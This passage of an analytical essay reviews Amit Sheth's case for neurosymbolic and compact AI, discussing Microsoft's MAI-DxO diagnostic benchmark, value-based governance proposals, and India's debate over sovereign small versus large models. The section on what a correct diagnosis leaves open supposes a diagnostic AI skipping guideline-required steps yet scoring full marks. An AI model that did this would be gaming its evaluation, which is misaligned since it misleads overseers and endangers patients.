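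Some of their examples of inconsistency are also doubtful. They treat "Should I take sedatives for coping with my relationship issues?" and "Should I take Xanax?" as the same question, but a careful doctor might well answer them differently. All seven models were ordinary LLMs, so the experiment documents a problem but doesn't test whether CREST solves it.

### Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors

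The best evidence that health care AI doesn't need explicit medical knowledge is the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which reaches difficult diagnoses without a medical knowledge graph. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a paper about the system in *Science*. Its test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to 박's Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of them correctly. General physicians diagnosed 22% correctly unaided and 36% with textbooks and web searches. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

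*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version worked. A case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The system can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A second LLM, which has the full case file, releases only the findings that the question or test would reveal. If the real doctors never ordered that test, the second LLM makes up a plausible result. A third LLM compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

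In MAI-DxO, a single LLM plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, another picks the tests that would best distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests of little value, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. The medical facts come from the LLM itself. Nori and colleagues describe one reference source, a hospital price list that the system uses to estimate what its tests would cost.

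Sheth could fairly reply that the five roles are process knowledge, since physicians helped design them and they set out a procedure that good diagnosticians follow. They also improved accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies. But the procedure is general, fits in a prompt, and contains no guideline for any particular disease. It also improved the best model's accuracy by less than the average. OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% with only brief instructions, with tests costing $7,850 per case. With the panel, it scored 79.9% at $2,397 per case, or 85.5% at nearly the original cost. The 2026 results follow the same pattern. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models.

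The comparison somewhat favors the AI, because the physicians were generalists working alone, whereas hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams. But Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) also describes a Harvard study in which an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on the records of real emergency patients. In one case, it correctly suspected that a history of lupus explained the patient's condition. Together, these studies make it hard to maintain that a system needs a medical knowledge graph to diagnose well.

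### What a correct diagnosis leaves open

Sheth's complaint was about explanations and guidelines, and an accuracy score measures neither. MAI-DxO does better on explanation than his account of neural networks would suggest. It produces a debate among five simulated doctors about likely diseases and the tests that would distinguish them, in medical language a doctor can follow. But Gaur and Sheth warn that an explanation added to a model's output may match its real decision process only by coincidence, and the same could be true of this debate.

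It is also unclear whether the system is safe for patients. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. In the 2025 version, the grading scale separated partly right answers from those likely to lead to harmful care, but the headline score counted both as wrong, so it doesn't show doctors how many failures were of each kind. Every case from the journal also involves a disease, so the cases can't show how often the system would order invasive tests for healthy people. Microsoft has since begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, 박 reports.

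The benchmark scored the final diagnosis and the cost of reaching it. A system could skip a step that a guideline requires, guess correctly and get full marks. Detecting this requires an explicit guideline, so Sheth's argument is strong here. But the guideline doesn't have to be inside the network. A hospital could compare the system's record of questions and tests with the guideline and send any departure to a doctor. For a chatbot talking to someone who may be suicidal, a check after the conversation would come too late, so a program would have to examine each message before the user sees it. ProKnow already did part of this by scoring each candidate question before the chatbot asked it.

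## How his position changed after ChatGPT: smaller models, regulation and India's AI policy

In January 2023 Seattle joined New York and Los Angeles in blocking ChatGPT in its schools. The Carolina News and Reporter, written by journalism students at the University of South Carolina, asked local educators what they thought. Sheth wanted schools to set a policy quickly because students might not learn in the meantime. "We can't take two years to get the policy", he said. He let applicants to his institute use ChatGPT as long as they said so, and added that using it well could impress him. At about the same time he gave his AAAI keynote on the failings of language models, but he did not object to people using them.

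### Writing values down

By December 2023 he was also asking whose standards an AI system should follow. *Neurosymbolic Value-Inspired AI (Why, What, and How)* (Sheth and Roy, 2023) argues that a driving system should know the traffic laws and behave ethically on the road, because society expects this of human drivers. Kaushik Roy, a doctoral student at Sheth's institute, co-wrote much of Sheth's work in this period.

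Sheth and Roy want these values to come from laws, policies and norms that trained officials have developed with the support of legislation. They don't want to take them directly from the preferences of a large crowd unless regulators audit those preferences first, because the crowd may share a bias. This objection goes further than the keynote's complaint that 40 labellers were too few, since it applies however many labellers are hired.

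Their design borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). It would work roughly like this:

1. A neural network handles routine situations by recognising familiar patterns.
2. A "metacognition" layer decides when a situation needs deliberation.
3. A symbolic program then reasons over a knowledge graph of social and ethical norms and a set of rules for laws and regulations.
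4. A shared notation carries information between the network and the graph, including how values change over time.

The values in the graph have to be unambiguous and open to revision and scrutiny. Sheth and Roy's example of scrutiny is that everybody can read the constitution. But courts spend years arguing about what constitutions mean, so a public text can still be ambiguous.

A harder problem arises in the driving example, where a bicycle suddenly enters the lane and the car must either hit it or swerve into oncoming traffic. The system could minimise deaths, or it could respect each person's right not to be deliberately put in danger. Sheth and Roy don't choose between these, and say only that the decision should follow from a clearly specified value system. An explicit rule has the advantage of letting a court see what the manufacturer had decided before the crash, but it wouldn't help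 the manufacturer decide. The proposal also relies on officials to speak for the public. If they don't, the graph will record the officials' values instead of the public's.

All this was a blueprint. The shared notation was still to be developed, and the neural networks would need redesigning.

In the keynote, Sheth had argued that probabilities over words don't supply common sense. In the paper, he and Roy also conceded that LLMs' success on the Winograd challenge was evidence that understanding meaning doesn't always require explicit, structured statements. (In a typical Winograd puzzle, the solver must work out what "it" refers to in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big".) They still thought that LLMs did "embarrassingly poorly" at intuitive physics, planning and sequences of cause and effect, which is a narrower claim than the keynote's and easier to test.

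### Governing AI like drivers and doctors

*Civilizing and Humanizing AI in the Age of Large Language Models* (2024), by Sheth, Roy and colleagues, extends the comparison between AI and people to governance. "Civilizing" AI means keeping its humanlike fluency while curbing faults such as hallucination and bias. "Humanizing" it means aligning it with human ethics, norms and laws. They argue that if AI becomes part of everyday life, it should face conditions and governance similar to those for people, such as drivers and health professionals.

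The comparison may support Sheth's argument less than it appears to. A driving examiner watches how someone drives and doesn't ask how their brain recognised the stop sign. By that standard, a purely neural system could earn a licence by passing enough tests. Medicine is closer to what Sheth wants, since doctors have to record reasons that a colleague can review. The article proposes no specific law and doesn't say which systems should face which controls.

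It is more favourable than the keynote to the AI companies' own methods. Sheth and colleagues credit human feedback with guiding models towards answers people find more acceptable and useful. They also credit Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against a written list of principles using feedback that comes partly from AI systems. They see promise in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts inside a neural network do. But they still warn that models trained in these ways hallucinate and are open to attack.

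Sheth and Roy had already granted in 2023 that human feedback and Constitutional AI had potential, so the praise for interpretability is newer. It matters for his argument because if engineers could reliably read a network's reasons from its internal workings, there would be less need to keep knowledge in a separate graph for people to inspect.

Sheth and colleagues also see industry shifting from purely statistical methods to the neurosymbolic ones they favor. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails lets developers set rules that keep a language model on topic, filter its language and limit which outside applications it can connect to. OpenAI had begun to use step-by-step rules to judge whether a model's outputs were safe. Sheth made a similar claim in the Data Science Central interview *Scaling knowledge graphs and neurosymbolic AI*, saying that industry as well as academia increasingly saw knowledge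 as necessary.

This is a very broad use of the word "neurosymbolic". A filter that blocks abusive language contains a handwritten rule, but no expert knowledge and hardly any reasoning. OpenAI uses its rules to judge what a network produces, but the network is still an ordinary language model. These examples support Sheth on assurance because they show that companies want explicit limits on what their models do, but they aren't evidence that companies are moving a model's knowledge into graphs.

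Constitutional AI provides much of what Sheth and Roy asked for, because its principles are explicit and anyone can read and criticise them. But training turns those principles into adjustments to the network's weights, so a reader cannot confirm that the model applies them.

Sheth and colleagues discuss the dangers of misuse, hallucination, bias and attacks that make a model misbehave. They refer once to "generalized forms of intelligence" but don't discuss superintelligence or a loss of human control over AI. Their article is about other subjects, so it doesn't show what Sheth thinks about either one.

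### A festival in the wrong month

Sheth, Pallagani and Roy (2024) argued in *Neurosymbolic AI for Enhancing Instructability in Generative AI* that LLMs couldn't reliably follow instructions with many steps. They cited a travel-planning test in which GPT-4 met every constraint for only 0.6% of requests. That result is weak evidence of how well the AI agents of late 2026 perform.

They proposed dividing the work among three components. A symbolic planner uses a library of templates to split the instruction into subtasks. A compact language model turns each subtask into specific actions. A third component carries out the actions and keeps an explicit record of what has happened, so it can adjust the plan if, say, an event moves.

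They illustrate this with a ten-day tour of Japan in cherry blossom season. One of the actions is to buy tickets for the Gion Matsuri parade in Kyoto on 4 April, but Gion Matsuri takes place in July. This is the kind of error they warn about in the article, which is about tying language models to the real world.

The mistake appears when the language model fills in the details. The planner's templates wouldn't catch it, because buying a festival ticket is sensible for a tourist. The article recommends up-to-date knowledge graphs, and one with festival dates would catch the mistake if someone entered the dates and the system checked them.

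### C3AN and "Small AI"

Sheth soon added the word "compact" to his programme. Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), including Sheth, wanted models for critical work in fields such as health care and finance to be custom-made, small enough to run where resources are limited, and grounded in rules and guidelines. Sheth, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed this in *C3AN* into a framework for custom, compact and composite AI that uses neurosymbolic methods. Sheth presented it himself in a December 2025 plenary talk, "Beyond LLMs and BigAI", whose abstract is in ACM IKDD's *Invited Talks*.

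| Part | Meaning | Was it in his earlier work? |
|---|---|---|
| Custom | Selected data, knowledge and workflows for one field or organisation | Yes, notably as process knowledge |
| Compact | Models that do well in one field without massive scale | Not prominently before 2024 |
| Composite | Several components that combine learning, reasoning and human feedback | Partly, in the 2021 design that paired a network with a symbolic program |
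| Neurosymbolic | Learning from data combined with explicit rules, guidelines, regulations and values | Yes, though values became prominent only in 2023 |

Sheth and colleagues call C3AN the fourth generation of AI, though in 2021 Sheth and Thirunarayan had assigned much the same mixture of data and knowledge to the third wave.

Building a system from several components no longer sets Sheth apart from the industry either. Microsoft's diagnostic panel, for example, uses one large general-purpose model in five roles. Sheth still differs in his view that the components should be small and specialised.

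One application is Nourich, which recommends recipes to people with a particular disease based on their health and tastes. A general chatbot can also recommend recipes, but a separate rule could reject any dish with too much potassium for a kidney patient and show the patient why. A second application, MAIC, supports staff who work on mental health and behavioural problems. The article's abstract presents both as illustrations and reports no accuracy, safety or cost figures. The obvious test for Nourich would be to compare it with a general model that has the same dietary rules in its prompt.

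The talk contrasts "Big AI", meaning expensive LLMs that hallucinate, with "Small AI", meaning small language models that are "more intelligent, robust and trustworthy". Sheth had denied in the keynote that size would cure hallucination, but the claim that smaller models are better is much stronger. The *SO-Arena* results for models released in two sizes, if anything, favour the larger ones. A small model with good rules may well beat a large model without them, but it probably starts at a disadvantage against a large model with the same rules.

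### Are large models too expensive?

Sheth also calls LLMs "expensive to train, expensive to use" in his abstract. The claim about training may be going out of date. Pratyush Kumar, co-founder of the Indian AI company Sarvam, said in Business Today's *There's no reason we can't do these things in India* (2026) that two years of better technology had reduced the cost of building such models, though he didn't say by how much.

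A fall like that would make "expensive to train" a weak long-term objection, at least for developers who don't need the best model available. The newest models can stay expensive while older levels of performance become cheap. Some of the same improvements probably help small models catch up with older large ones, which would strengthen the case for compact models. But many of those small models are general-purpose, so they are weaker evidence for custom systems.

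The cost of use is harder to judge, because a chatbot that is cheap or free to use may still be expensive to run. Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's other co-founder, told Business Today (2026) that spending billions on a product and giving it away would count as "dumping" in any other industry.

Custom systems cost money too, because somebody has to collect the rules, put them into a graph and keep them current. Sheth told Data Science Central that his group's platform, EMPWR, automates much of this work, and that building a graph with 10 million nodes is a challenge without such tools. If LLMs take over more of the work, cheaper LLMs will make Sheth's systems cheaper as well. A better argument for compact models than their price may be that a hospital or factory can run one on its own machines and keep its data there.

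### A national institute for smaller models

In January 2026 Sheth's preference for small models became part of a proposal for India. IAIRO, the research organisation he directs, launched in New Delhi on 30 January and has its headquarters in GIFT City, a business district in Gujarat. The Secretariat's *GIFT City Gets Nod To Set Up India's First National AI Research Body* describes IAIRO as a partnership between the central government, the Gujarat government and the Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance.

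In a press release carried in The Week's *India Signals Shift from AI Vision to Sovereign Execution* (2026), IAIRO promises to do for Indian AI what the space agency ISRO did for space. It rejects consumer LLMs as "monolithic and generalistic" and lists the four parts of C3AN as the alternative. Sheth avoids consumer LLMs because he thinks they take massive resources and are quickly becoming a commodity.

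He also wrote a position paper for the launch, *Sovereign AI for India's Strategic Autonomy*. According to Business Today's *India launches IAIRO to move from AI strategy to sovereign execution* (2026), it argues that India should develop AI systems that serve domestic priorities and are governed by national institutions. The paper adds a call for national control to his earlier argument about reliability and explanation.

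The two reasons are hard to reconcile. If LLMs are becoming a commodity, India can buy them from the cheapest seller, but a low price doesn't remove any strategic danger in depending on foreign AI.

In June 2026 Sheth made the case for Small AI to the drug industry at a conference in Ahmedabad. *India Needs Its Own 'Small AI', Never Mind ChatGPT* (2026), published by The Secretariat, which organised the event, reports that he said industrial AI, unlike consumer AI, can't tolerate minor errors. He said knowledge graphs could speed up drug discovery, improve quality control and help companies comply with the different rules of India, the US, the UK and Europe.

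Compliance suits his approach well because the rules are already written down, they differ between countries, and an inspector may ask which one a factory followed. Another of his examples, spotting production problems in real time, depends more on recognising patterns in data, which he says neural networks are good at. The report gives no results from a working system. Sheth was also recommending Small AI to an industry whose association is one of IAIRO's partners.

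The institute has since moved closer to government. IBM (2026) announced that it and IAIRO intend to advise Gujarat's Department of Science and Technology on industrial AI. The department's secretary sits on IAIRO's board.

### The case for large Indian models

Raghavan wants India to build the kind of model that Sheth would leave to others. In February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Sarvam launched a language model with 105 billion parameters. Raghavan said there that India must develop the technology from the foundations up or become a "digital colony" (NewsDrum, 2026). He told Outlook Business that without ambition as a country, "we will just do small things".

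Raghavan expanded on this in the joint interview with Kumar in Business Today. When India began Aadhaar, its digital identity system, foreign companies owned the technical standards. India built its own system on open standards, and a set of public digital services followed. Raghavan thinks AI could develop the same way, so he cares less about how Sarvam's model compares with the best foreign one today.

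Raghavan put Sarvam's funding at $25–30 million, which is hard to reconcile with Sheth's talk of massive resources. The government subsidised the computing by about ₹990 million (roughly $11 million), according to AIM Media House's *How Cypher Hosted India's Sovereign LLM Conversation Before It Became National Policy* (2026). Raghavan also conceded that companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars were clearly ahead. Sarvam's experience therefore suggests that India can afford a useful large model, but not necessarily one of the best. Raghavan also has an interest in the matter, since he wants the government to be an early customer for Indian models.

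Sheth was on stage at Cypher, a Bengaluru conference, in October 2026, according to Cypher's *Agenda* (2026). A year earlier, the conference had held a formal debate on whether India should build its own models. The side in favour argued from control over data, strategic independence and Indian languages. The other side replied that adapting existing models is cheaper, that India has too few specialists to spread across several projects, and that businesses need something that works now. AIM Media House, which runs the conference, concludes that the national budget has since settled the debate in favour of building, though the budget shows only which side persuaded the government.

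S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, said in NDTV's *No More Borrowed AI, India Needs Independent Models With "Kill Switch"* that using open models and concentrating on applications had been "fairly sound advice". The ministry decided that India needed its own models in some areas, partly so that nobody abroad could switch them off, but he added that they needn't be very large. The state-funded BharatGen model has 17 billion weights. Sheth's abstracts give no size limit for "compact", so it is hard to say whether BharatGen qualifies. The head of the IndiaAI Mission, which funds both Sarvam and BharatGen, is due to join IAIRO's board.

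Others in India hold views similar to Sheth's. Speakers at a New Delhi conference in June 2026 urged the country to skip general-purpose models and build for particular industries, according to *India's AI Strategy* (2026). In November a centre at IIT Madras released a framework for "frugal AI", as Deccan Chronicle's *IIT-M Researchers Moot 'Frugal AI' Model For India* (2026) reported.

Naveen Ashish and Jaijit Bhattacharya share Sheth's doubts about model size but agree with Raghavan that India should build its own LLMs. In Outlook Business' *Why India Must Build Its Own Language Models*, they argue that India can afford to do so because smarter design and cleaner data can beat sheer scale. They expect imported models to keep falling short in a country with 22 official languages.

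One technique they recommend is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". This complicates the case for Small AI as a route to independence, because somebody has to build the teacher. The owner of a foreign teacher can refuse access to the next version, though nobody can switch off a student already running on an Indian company's machines. If the teacher has to be Indian, Sheth's small models will need a large model like Raghavan's.
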